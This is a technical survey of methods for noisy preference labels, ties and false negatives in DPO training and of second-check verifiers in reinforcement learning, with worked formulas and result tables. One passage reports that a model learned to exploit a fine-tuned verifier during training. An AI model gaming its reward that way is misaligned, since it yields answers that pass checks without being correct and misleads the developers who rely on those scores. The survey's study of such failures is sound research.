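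Here $m$ is the DPO margin under the rewritten instruction, $g$ is the number of constraints on which the responses differ, and $\gamma$ is 0.05. At the start of training, a pair with $g = 5$ has a weight of $0.56\beta$, compared with $0.51\beta$ for a pair with $g = 1$.

The method uses each pair of responses twice. The second time, the other response is the chosen one, and A, B and C are reversed instead. Neither response is always rejected, which should prevent some of the damage that a fixed order causes. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method's average score was 67.1 on one test of instruction-following, compared with 62.5 for DPO, and 69.2 on another, compared with 66.7. It also did better with 5,000 pairs than DPO did with 20,000, so the gain does not come from having more data.

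Two responses that meet exactly the same constraints cannot form a pair, so ties drop out automatically. But Huang, Lin and colleagues note that some constraints have no usable opposite. Developers should not reverse a correctness constraint, for example, because reversing "the answer must be true" would train the model to state falsehoods on request.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The most successful has six reward models compare the two answers in each pair, and removes the pair if more than half of them prefer the rejected answer. They attribute its advantage over a single judge partly to pairs whose answers are similar in quality, which they say get mixed votes and are therefore more likely to be removed. But a majority vote is poor at finding such ties, though it is good at finding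 reversed pairs. If each reward model decided a tie by a coin flip, four or more of the six would prefer the rejected answer only 34% of the time, whereas a single judge would do so 50% of the time.

To remove ties, a filter has to require agreement among the judges before it keeps a pair. In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 pairs. In 1,500 of them, the rejected answer is a false negative, as good as the chosen one. In another 2,500 it is a hard true negative, which is wrong but plausible, and in the other 6,000 it is an easy true negative. Six independent judges each prefer the chosen answer with probability 0.50 when the rejected answer is a false negative, 0.75 when it is a hard true negative, and 0.98 when it is an easy one. A loose filter drops a pair if at least four judges prefer the rejected answer, and a strict filter keeps a pair only if at least five prefer the chosen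 one.

| | No filter | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 1,500 | 984 | 164 |
| Hard true negatives | 2,500 | 2,406 | 1,335 |
| Easy true negatives | 6,000 | 6,000 | 5,966 |
| Pairs kept | 10,000 | 9,390 | 7,465 |
| Share of false negatives | 15.0% | 10.5% | 2.2% |

The loose filter removes 610 pairs, most of them false negatives, but leaves two thirds of the false negatives in the data. The strict filter removes 89% of the false negatives, but it also removes 1,199 true negatives, nearly all of them hard. That is a considerable loss, since hard negatives were the most useful negatives in contrastive learning on images.

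Real judges make many of the same mistakes, so the strict filter would do worse than this estimate. If the six judges were equivalent to only two independent ones and both had to agree, a quarter of the false negatives would remain instead of a ninth.

### Pairs with a persistently negative margin

The last filter uses the model being trained as an additional judge. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the model's margins to find pairs that look reversed or tied. It starts after a warm-up period, and removing this delay was one of the two changes that hurt its results most. It corrects these pairs instead of deleting them, on the grounds that a reversed pair still contains useful information.

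A negative margin is an unreliable sign of a false negative. If "Green" is always the rejected answer and nothing else in the data supports it, the model learns the ranking and the margin becomes positive. The filter therefore works only when other data support "Green". It can also delete pairs that correct a confident error, because those can have negative margins too, and so preserve some of the overconfidence the developer wants to remove.

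*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) supports this caution. Reversing the 40% of pairs that were hardest for the model to learn hardly improved performance, so most of these pairs were probably not mislabelled. Training on a selected half of the data still beat the standard methods. Larger models benefited more from difficult pairs, so a threshold that suits a small model may be too strict for a large one.

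### How filtering goes wrong

If a filter is too strict, only easy negatives remain. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) raised the minimum rating gap between the two answers from one point to five. The number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, and the average rating of the rejected answers fell from 3.70 to 0.92, while the average for the chosen answers stayed between 5.8 and 6.0. A developer can detect this problem by checking whether the rejected answers have very low ratings, or whether the model already ranks nearly every pair correctly before training. At larger gaps, a stronger teacher model had also written a higher share of the chosen answers, which may train the model to assert things it does not know.

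Keeping only easy negatives may be particularly bad for honesty. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) found that pairs with small gaps gave worse results under ordinary DPO, but it cites earlier work in which dropping the difficult pairs hurt performance on truthfulness tasks. Some methods deliberately select close pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps, and *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) favours questions whose answers are all good and similar in quality. Ties and false negatives are common among such pairs, so a developer who uses one of these methods should first verify that the rejected answers are wrong.

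The second failure is that questions with many valid answers disappear. If a model always names a real colour of the rainbow, every pair it produces is a tie, and a good filter drops them all. Questions the model usually gets right also become rare. With five samples per question, as in *Q-Reflector*, a question the model answers correctly 95% of the time yields at least one wrong answer only 23% of the time. The developer can detect these losses by counting how many pairs survive for each type of question.

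Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, had a similar problem when they filtered five public preference sets by prompt quality and reward model scores. They report that requests for information fell from 48.6% of the largest original set to 28.5% of the filtered mixture, and reasoning questions fell from 19.0% to 5.8%, so they added some back. These shares are rough at best. The last step added 3,000 examples to 187,000 and supposedly raised the share of information requests from 33.4% to 38.7%, which would take about 11,000 more of those requests.

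Finally, the filter may use a judge that penalises hedges. When a hedged correct answer has lost to a plain one, such a judge scores the plain answer clearly higher, so the filter keeps the false negative. When a hedged correct answer has rightly beaten a plain wrong one, the judge often scores the wrong answer higher, and the filter deletes the pair. Even the best of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored the hedged correct answer higher only about half the time, so a filter based on any of them would delete roughly half of these useful pairs or more. A fall in the share of hedged answers among the chosen responses, relative to the rejected ones, is a sign of this problem. The same check works for abstentions.

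### Filtered against unfiltered data

Yeh and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on four data sets, before and after cleaning. A separate reward model scored the results:

| Data set | No cleaning | One judge (GPT-4o) | Majority of six reward models | All six reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.11 | 7.29 | 6.28 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.19 | 4.25 | 4.05 |
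| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.93 | 8.48 | 3.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.83 | 5.21 |

Depending on the filter, a pair was removed if the judge or a set number of reward models preferred its rejected answer. The majority filter did best on all four sets, and removing pairs generally worked better than swapping their answers. But the detailed results are hard to trust. The filter that required all six reward models to agree halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, though it should have scored between no cleaning and the majority filter because it removes only some of the pairs that the majority filter removes. The scores are also weak evidence about honesty, since they came from a reward model that may prefer models that hedge less.

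Djuhera and colleagues compared their first filtered mixture with the best original set on 14 benchmarks. Average accuracy rose only from 54.0 to 54.2 for a Llama model and from 59.6 to 60.5 for a Qwen model. After they added examples back, the averages reached 56.0 and 62.1. The mixture draws on five sources, so these gains do not come from filtering alone.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests that filters help least where false negatives are most likely. Its filter is meant to drop labels from careless raters. When the two answers came from models of very different sizes, filtering raised the model's score from 58% to 64%. When both came from the same model, filtering left the score at 59%, although a perfect filter would have raised it to 67%.

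A search for 2025 and 2026 experiments found no comparison of filtered and unfiltered pairs that measured calibration. The nearest evidence is a small study of a classifier for polarising posts, *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026). With 330 pairs, filtered for duplicates and length, the classifier missed 132 posts and raised 155 false alarms. With all 721 pairs, it missed 64 and raised 274. The choice of pairs changed how readily the classifier flagged posts, a change barely visible in the F1 scores of 0.789 and 0.764. Xie and colleagues measured calibration after DPO but had no unfiltered version for comparison.

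A developer can fill this gap for a particular data set by training one model on the filtered pairs, one on all pairs, and one on a random sample as large as the filtered set. Without the third model, a drop in overconfidence might only be the result of training on fewer pairs. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) uses random removal in this way, though it measures how well the model ranks unseen pairs.

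## Softening or correcting the preference labels

A developer who suspects that a pair is a tie, but isn't sure, can weaken its label instead of deleting it. DPO treats every label as certain, whereas a soft label gives the probability that the chosen answer is better, for instance 0.9 for a fairly reliable pair and 0.5 for a tie. This probability can come from the share of raters who preferred the chosen answer, a judge's scores, or a guess about the error rate of the whole data set.

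### Three losses from 2023 and 2024

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to Eric Mitchell (2023), uses label smoothing. It mixes DPO's loss for the pair as labelled with the loss for the same pair in reverse. If $\varepsilon$ is the assumed chance that the label is wrong and $m$ is the margin,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

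Up to the constant factor $\beta$, cDPO's push on the margin is $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$, while plain DPO's is $\sigma(-m)$, which is always positive. cDPO's push reaches zero at $m=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ and turns negative beyond it, so its loss has a minimum at a finite margin.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that this biases the result, because the model learns a weaker preference than clean labels would teach. Their own robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

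$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The push is now $\sigma(-m)+c$, with $c=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$. It is stronger than DPO's on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, but the errors cancel on average. Let $m$ be the margin towards the truly better answer, and let the label be reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. The average push is then

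$$(1-\varepsilon)\bigl[\sigma(-m)+c\bigr]-\varepsilon\bigl[\sigma(m)+c\bigr]=\sigma(-m)$$

which is what DPO would apply to clean labels.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) introduces a third loss, GDPO. It replaces each answer's probability with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities. With a soft label $p$, the growth factor of the chosen answer becomes $g_w^{\,p}\,g_l^{\,1-p}$ and that of the rejected one $g_w^{\,1-p}\,g_l^{\,p}$. Taking the log of their ratio leaves the ordinary margin times $2p-1$:

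$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\bigl((2p-1)\,m\bigr)$$

The table gives the push at three margins. A negative number means that training moves the model back towards the rejected answer.

| Loss | At $m=0$ | At $m=\ln 9\approx 2.2$ | At $m=4$ | Push ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | no finite margin |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.40 | 0 | −0.08 | 2.2 |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | no finite margin |
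| GDPO, $p=0.9$ | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.03 | no finite margin |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 0 | −0.40 | −0.48 | 0 |
| GDPO, $p=0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | every margin |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The last three rows show what happens to a known tie. GDPO applies no push, which has the same effect as deleting the pair. rDPO divides by zero, and no correction could work there because coin-flip labels contain no information about the true order. cDPO pulls the margin back to zero whenever other pairs have moved it. The GDPO paper criticizes this as an unnecessary update that forces the two likelihoods into balance, but a margin of zero only restores their ratio from before training. This is an advantage for a developer who wants to keep a range of correct answers.

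On pairs that aren't ties, GDPO and cDPO begin with the same push but soon differ. GDPO was designed to keep widening the margin, so it changes how much each pair counts without limiting how far the model can go. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, cDPO accurately reproduced the training distribution, including a peak at actions with low rewards, while DPO and GDPO moved probability to actions with high rewards. The paper regards cDPO's accuracy as a fault because a model trained this way would give a poor answer if it always chose the most likely one.

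### A 90% target still allows extreme probabilities

cDPO looks like the best of the three for calibration, because it has a finite target. But the target applies to the margin, and the margin contains the factor $\beta$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the best margin is $\ln 9$. The ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's has then grown by a factor of

$$e^{m/\beta} = 9^{1/\beta}$$

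At the common setting $\beta=0.1$ this is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

In the earlier example, "Red" and "Green" start at 0.40 each and the wrong answer "Brown" at 0.20, with a separate logit for each. At the minimum of the smoothed loss, "Red" has a probability of 0.99999 and "Green" about three in ten billion, even though "Green" has a 10% chance of being the better answer under the soft label. The label of 0.9 describes how often "Red" should win a comparison, which differs from how often the model should say "Red".

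The two numbers would agree at $\beta=1$, where the factor is 9. A developer who keeps $\beta=0.1$ and wants the ratio to grow no more than tenfold needs a label of about 0.56. Smaller values of $\beta$ make the target more extreme. *PLC-DPO* uses $\beta=0.01$ in its experiments, which gives a factor of $9^{100}$, a 96-digit number.

The effect also depends on the answer's length. If the whole change falls on the chosen answer and it has 200 tokens, a factor of 3.5 billion makes each token only about 12% more likely. In a one-word answer, the whole factor can fall on a single token. Label smoothing therefore offers the least protection on short factual answers, where overconfidence is easiest to measure.

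Actual training may stop long before the margin reaches its target, and shared parameters change the outcome. The calculation shows only that a soft label does not by itself produce moderate probabilities.

### One noise rate for every pair

Random flips are errors that could fall on any pair, such as a rater's misclick. A false negative that comes from a stored reference answer is different, because the reference always wins. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give an equation that makes the difference precise. Let $a$ be the true probability that "Red" beats "Green", and $q$ the share of labels in which it does. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the chance that a label flips when "Red" should have won, and $\varepsilon_1$ the chance when "Green" should have won. Then

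$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,a + \varepsilon_1\,(1-a)$$

For a tie, $a=\tfrac12$. If both flip rates are equal, $q$ is also $\tfrac12$ whatever the rate, so random flipping at equal rates cannot produce data in which "Red" always beats "Green". Such data would require $\varepsilon_0=0$ and $\varepsilon_1=1$, meaning that the label is never wrong in one direction and always wrong in the other.

A loss with one global rate therefore makes the wrong correction. rDPO in effect solves the equation for $a$, assuming equal rates. With $q=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it gets $0.9/0.8=1.125$, which is impossible for a probability, so its push on such a pair never drops below 0.125 and its loss has no lower limit. rDPO does more harm than plain DPO on false negatives of this kind.

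cDPO errs in the safer direction, but it still treats ties and true negatives alike. If 15% of the pairs are ties and the other labels are right, the correct soft labels are 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.925. Applying 0.925 everywhere slightly weakens the good pairs and leaves most of the push on the ties.

Even Qu, Li and Yuan, whose theory allows each pair its own two rates, tested their method on random flips.

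### How the early losses performed

rDPO works as intended when labels are flipped at random at a known rate. Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the preference pairs and trained a small model to write positive film reviews. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score, where 1 is best, was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO. The rDPO score matched that of DPO on clean data. By their theory, at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO would on clean labels, or 25 times as many at 40% noise.

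Results on ordinary preference data are less favourable. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on three data sets, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. With no added flips, rDPO did worse than DPO in all six combinations of model and data set. It did better in three of the six at 20% and in all six at 40%. These rDPO results are consistent with a correction that helps when random flips are common and does harm when they are rare. cDPO did worse than DPO in 12 of the 18 settings. It fell furthest behind on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, where it won 58.9% of comparisons and DPO won 82.7%.

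### Judging each pair: ROPO and RE-PO

A natural next step is to estimate the reliability of each pair during training. ROPO does this by changing the weight that DPO gives to pairs the model orders contrary to their labels. Its push is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[1+\alpha\,\sigma(m)\bigr]$$

with $\alpha=14$ in the main experiments. At a margin of −4, where DPO is close to its maximum push, ROPO's has dropped to 0.31 on a scale whose maximum is 1. But the push is strongest near a margin of zero, where it is about 1. A pair on which the model is undecided, as it might well be about a tie, gets nearly the full force.

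ROPO then discards the pairs with the highest loss, usually the top 20%. In one test on summaries with artificially flipped labels, 60% of the discarded pairs were flipped, compared with 34% when Liang and colleagues selected pairs by DPO's loss. To replace a discarded pair, they sample new answers from the model, form pairs in which one of the original answers is preferred to a new one, and add the pair with the lowest loss. This labels the model's new answer as rejected without checking it, so the replacement step can create new false negatives. The new pairs also contributed much of the benefit. On UltraFeedback without added flips, Mistral-7B scored 90.6% with DPO, 89.4% with ROPO's loss and filter, and 91.1% once the new pairs were included.

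Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability $w$ that each label is correct, and use it as that pair's soft label. The estimate combines the model's present view, $\sigma(m)$, with the reliability $r$ of whoever supplied the label:

$$w = \frac{\sigma(m)\,r}{\sigma(m)\,r+\sigma(-m)\,(1-r)}$$

Training alternates between updating the model with these soft labels and setting each rater's reliability $r$ to the average of $w$ over that rater's labels. At the start every margin is 0, so $w=r$. With the usual initial reliability of 0.9, RE-PO begins as ordinary label smoothing.

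In one clear example of a false negative, RE-PO estimated the probability that the preference label was correct at about 0.037. The prompt asked for the topic of a text about a South Korean historical film, as a single number from 1 to 14. Both answers began with the correct number, 13. The rejected answer then added a short explanation and stopped, while the chosen one continued with a long series of invented texts and classifications, several of them wrong.

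When RE-PO uses DPO's loss, its formulas imply that a very low $w$ greatly weakens the push towards the chosen answer but does not reverse it, although Cao and colleagues write that it does. The push is $w-\sigma(m)$, which is positive whenever the reliability is above one half. If the reliability is 0.9, the push on the film example is about 0.03, while DPO's would be nearly 1. RE-PO reduces the push much less for a tie at margin zero, where $w$ is 0.9 and the push is 0.40, the same as under cDPO.

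On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges a model's answers against those of another model, RE-PO gave Mistral-7B a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5%, compared with 28.5% for DPO, 29.7% for label smoothing and 28.1% for rDPO. The gain depends heavily on settings such as the initial reliability. The win rate was about 31% when this was set to 0.99 or 0.75 instead of 0.9. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as reliable.

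### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO (August 2026) is the newest of these methods and the only one with a separate category for ties. It divides each pair's weight among three possibilities: the label is right (clean), the label is reversed (flipped), or neither answer should win (tied). The steps below work through an invented pair with a margin of 0.1, using the temperatures from the paper's default recipe.

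1. Compute the margin as in DPO. The model has moved slightly towards the chosen answer.
2. Subtract a running average of recent margins and divide by their running standard deviation. If these are 0.5 and 0.4, the standardised margin is $z=(0.1-0.5)/0.4=-1$.
3. Score the three possibilities. Each score is the log of a fixed starting weight plus a term for the evidence: $z/0.55$ for clean, $-z/0.55$ for flipped, and $-|z|/1.15$ for tied.
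4. Convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. With equal starting weights, the result is 0.02 for clean, 0.91 for flipped and 0.06 for tied.
5. Combine three losses using these weights. They are DPO's loss, DPO's loss with the answers swapped, and $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which pulls the margin towards zero. The weights count as constants in this step, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing its own classification.
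6. Mix the result with the ordinary DPO loss. The corrected loss counts for more when one possibility clearly dominates, up to a maximum of 85%. Here it gets 76%. During the first 7% of training it gets nothing.

For this pair, DPO's push would be +0.48, but PLC-DPO's is −0.27. Training now favours the rejected answer, although the model had been moving towards the chosen one. This happens because step 2 compares each margin with the average, so a pair that the model learns more slowly than most can count as flipped even if its margin is positive.

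The tie category is weak by design. Its evidence term is never above zero, so a pair with an exactly average margin keeps its starting weights. If those weights are equal, no category outweighs the others and the method applies plain DPO to the pair.

### Results and tie tests

*PLC-DPO* reports win rates against DPO, where 50% means no difference, for 57 combinations of model, training data and benchmark. Unless stated otherwise, a reward model from the Skywork family judged the answers.

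| Training data | rDPO | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 45.4 | 48.0 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| HH-Golden | 78.9 | 50.4 | 39.0 | 74.3 |
| Nectar-60k | 49.2 | 49.9 | 34.6 | 50.6 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 48.1 | 48.8 | 48.9 | 50.2 |
| All 57 | 55.5 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 60.5 |

PLC-DPO has the best average, but nearly all of its advantage over DPO comes from two data sets. The older methods rank differently here than in their own papers, with RE-PO slightly below DPO on UltraFeedback.

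In the main comparison, which covers three models and seven benchmarks, cDPO scored below DPO in 18 of 21 cases and rDPO did in 14. However, the rDPO baseline may not be the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues derived, because the paper credits it to work on response length. Every score also compares a method with a single DPO run. When the researchers trained DPO with three random seeds and compared those models with the same run, DPO averaged 47.6 on AlpacaEval 2, 46.9 on UltraFeedback and 41.3 on the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, so a score a few points below 50 doesn't show that a method is worse than DPO.

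For the main tie test, the researchers replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored answers, in random order. They then trained PLC-DPO, RE-PO and DPO on each version. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30%. RE-PO's rose from 46.8% to 51.6%. Some of this increase may come from the ties making DPO worse.

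The category for ties seems to have contributed little. When a PLC-DPO model trained on ordinary data classified the pairs, the average weights were these:

| | Clean | Flipped | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ties | 0.711 | 0.194 | 0.094 |
| Other pairs | 0.789 | 0.127 | 0.084 |

PLC-DPO still gives an exact tie most of its weight as a correctly labelled, or clean, pair. On MultiPref, a data set with several human raters per pair, the tied weight averaged 0.081 when the raters agreed and 0.100 when most called the pair a tie. This increase is in the right direction but too small to change how the model trains on any one pair. Removing the tied category lowered the average win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 59.0 to 57.6, while removing the flipped category lowered it to 51.6. PLC-DPO probably protects against ties mainly because its clean and flipped weights partly cancel. During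 training on data with 5% added ties, the difference between those two weights was 4.5 times smaller on the ties.

Which answer was labeled as preferred in these ties was also random, which is the easier case even for DPO. A correct alternative that is always rejected would normally pass as clean, just as a filter based on negative margins misses it.

Most of the papers on these six methods measure success by win rates or reward scores, so none of the gains above is evidence of better calibration.

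### Can a model correct its own training data?

A filter based on the model's own margins can delete pairs that correct a confident error. Reversing those pairs' labels could do more harm, because it would train the model to repeat the error. *PLC-DPO* uses several checks to address this risk.

With 20% of the labels flipped, the weight on "flipped" averaged 0.47 for the altered pairs and 0.20 for the rest, and it identified the altered pairs with an AUC of 0.73. Extending the period of plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training did not change that AUC, so early mistakes do not seem to accumulate. On 8,000 held-out pairs, the weight also predicted where a separate reward model would disagree with the label, with an AUC of 0.78. That reward model comes from the same work as the one that judged the win rates, so the two results could share a bias. A smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge also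 favoured PLC-DPO over DPO, with win rates of 56.75% on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.25% on Vicuna.

A further test is much less reassuring. The researchers flipped labels on pairs they describe as hard, and recorded the same weight:

| Share of labels flipped | Altered pairs | Other pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

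An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. With 5% or 10% of the labels flipped, PLC-DPO was more likely to reverse a label that the researchers had left alone than one they had flipped. They note that unflipped pairs can contain natural errors, which would lower the AUC even for a good detector. Those errors may explain an AUC near 0.5, but are unlikely to explain one of 0.29. Another possible reason, which the objection predicts, is that on hard pairs the model already favors the opposite of the original label, so a flipped label agrees with the model and passes as clean.

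The margin starts at zero for every pair, so a pair's classification depends on how training on the other pairs has moved its margin, and not directly on the model's initial preferences. PLC-DPO should therefore be good at correcting scattered errors that contradict the rest of the data, but bad at correcting repeated errors.

Preference data may repeat such an error about hedging. Suppose the plain answer wins in most pairs that include a hedged answer, but in a minority a correct hedged answer rightly beats a confident wrong one. The model learns to prefer plain answers, the minority pairs get below-average margins, and PLC-DPO may reverse their labels. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a developer can check for it much as with a biased filter, by measuring whether hedges and abstentions are more common among the chosen answers in pairs classified as flipped than among those in the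 full data.

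## Giving rejected answers a second check with a verifier

Soft labels suit a fixed set of preference pairs. In reinforcement learning, a verifier marks new answers at every step, so a developer can try to correct its marks before the model learns from them. Usually, a rule-based verifier marks every answer, and a language model then rechecks only the answers the verifier rejected. An answer earns the reward if either one accepts it.

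Checking only the rejected answers works because nearly all the mistakes rule-based verifiers make are rejections of correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that over 99% of the maths answers such verifiers accepted were correct, so checking those again would use more compute for little benefit. It could also do harm, since small models sometimes overthink an easy case and reject a correct answer. A model that checks only the rejections cannot create a new false negative, though it can still accept a wrong answer.

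In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct. The rules accept 516 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, a false-negative rate of 14%. The second verifier checks the 484 rejected answers and accepts 42 of the 84 correct ones and 12 of the 400 wrong ones. The false-negative rate falls to 7%, and the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) rises from 0 to 3%. Huang and colleagues' test of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one maths data set implies roughly these rates.

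### Gains in training

After auditing rejected answers, Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reads the question, the reference answer and the final answer from the model being trained, then outputs "True" or "False". They trained TinyV on 159,000 real and synthetic examples, half of them correct answers. They also tried a version that reasons before answering, but it was too slow for reinforcement learning. TinyV adds about 6% to the computation needed for training.

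Much of the benefit should come early in training. At the start, the rules marked every answer wrong on 50% of the questions, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. Language model judges rejected every answer on only 35%, so a second check can make the other 15% useful for training.

Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the rules alone and with TinyV added:

| Test | Qwen2.5, rules only | Qwen2.5, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math, with TinyV |
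|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard to verify. On the other three tests, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The grading could have understated or overstated the gain. The rule-based verifier graded those three tests, and it may have rejected correct answers written in forms that only TinyV had rewarded during training. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, and it may share some mistakes with TinyV, which was trained on language models' labels. Xu and colleagues also chose training questions on which the rules had already rejected correct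 answers, so the gain from training on an ordinary data set would probably be smaller.

A developer could instead train only on questions that the rules can grade reliably. Xu and colleagues tried this with a set of questions that have simple answers, and the averages were 49.2% and 56.6%, lower than when they trained on the harder-to-verify questions using the rules alone. The two sets also differ in other ways, but the result is a reason not to discard a question just because its answer is hard to check.

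Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier from the rules of Math-Verify and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which had no special training for the task. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, against 55.0% with the rules alone. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer, but running the rules-only version for longer did not close the gap. In general science, where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid's advantage grew to 3.6 points.

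More accurate verifiers have improved training surprisingly little. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepSeek model to judge answers, it recognised 62% of overlooked correct answers, up from 49%. But the model trained with this verifier averaged only 55.6% accuracy, because it learned to exploit the verifier. xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it instead for rewards improved results by only 0.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey. All these figures measure accuracy, so the effect of a second check on calibration is unknown.

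### How random errors weaken the signal

Part of the reason for these small gains is that GRPO tolerates random errors fairly well. Let $f$ be the verifier's false-negative rate, $g$ its false-positive rate, and $a$ the share of the model's answers to a question that are correct. A correct answer then earns an average reward of $1-f$ and a wrong one earns $g$. The average over all answers is

$$\bar r = a(1-f) + (1-a)g = g + aJ, \qquad J = 1 - f - g$$

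GRPO subtracts this average from every reward, which leaves

$$\text{correct: } (1-f)-\bar r = (1-a)J \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } g-\bar r = -aJ$$

With a perfect verifier, $J=1$ and the two values are $1-a$ and $-a$. Random errors multiply both by $J$, so correct answers still gain on average if $J$ is positive. When $J=0$ the marks carry no information, and when $J$ is negative they train the model towards wrong answers.

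In the example of 1,000 answers, adding the second verifier to the rules raises $J$ from 0.86 to 0.90, which makes the signal about 5% stronger. Even a perfect second verifier would make the signal only 16% stronger, so a large gain in accuracy would be surprising if the errors were random.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the kind of error matters. *Rate or Fate?* tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote Python programs. It reversed a reliable checker's verdicts at chosen rates and repeated the training five times at each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

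| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

With $J$ at 0.3 in both cases, the model learned more from a verifier that missed 70% of correct programs than from one that accepted 70% of wrong ones. The paper connects this result with its theory of how fast errors disappear late in training, but the theory predicts the opposite, that learning is faster when there are no false negatives.

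The standard deviation explains this better. For a question the model gets right 13% of the time, averaged over all possible groups of eight answers, the push towards correct answers is 33% as strong as with a perfect verifier if every verifier error is a false negative. It is 27% as strong if every error is a false positive. The two figures swap for a question the model gets right 87% of the time. False positives therefore weaken this push more than false negatives do on hard questions, and less on easy ones, at least when the errors are random.

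### Whether more training makes up for the errors

The theory in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that random errors only delay learning for any positive $J$, so more training could make up for them. At $J=0.5$, it would take about twice as many steps. But the theory makes an exception for training with the common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Errors weaken the learning signal but not the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy.

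The experimental evidence is mixed. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports tests on two small Qwen models in which the accuracy gap persisted even when the researchers sampled many more answers per question. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with no reward errors. A Llama model in the same study collapsed with the rewards reversed for 30% of the questions.

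Qwen's results may overstate how much error other models can tolerate. In another study from the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, although $J$ is zero for such rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions.

A perfect verifier would also not keep a model's answers varied. In the theory of *Rate or Fate?*, the correct answer with the highest starting probability gradually displaces the other correct ones, even when the verifier accepts them all. If the verifier accepts "Green", training no longer penalises it directly, but "Red" may still displace it if "Red" was slightly more likely at the start.

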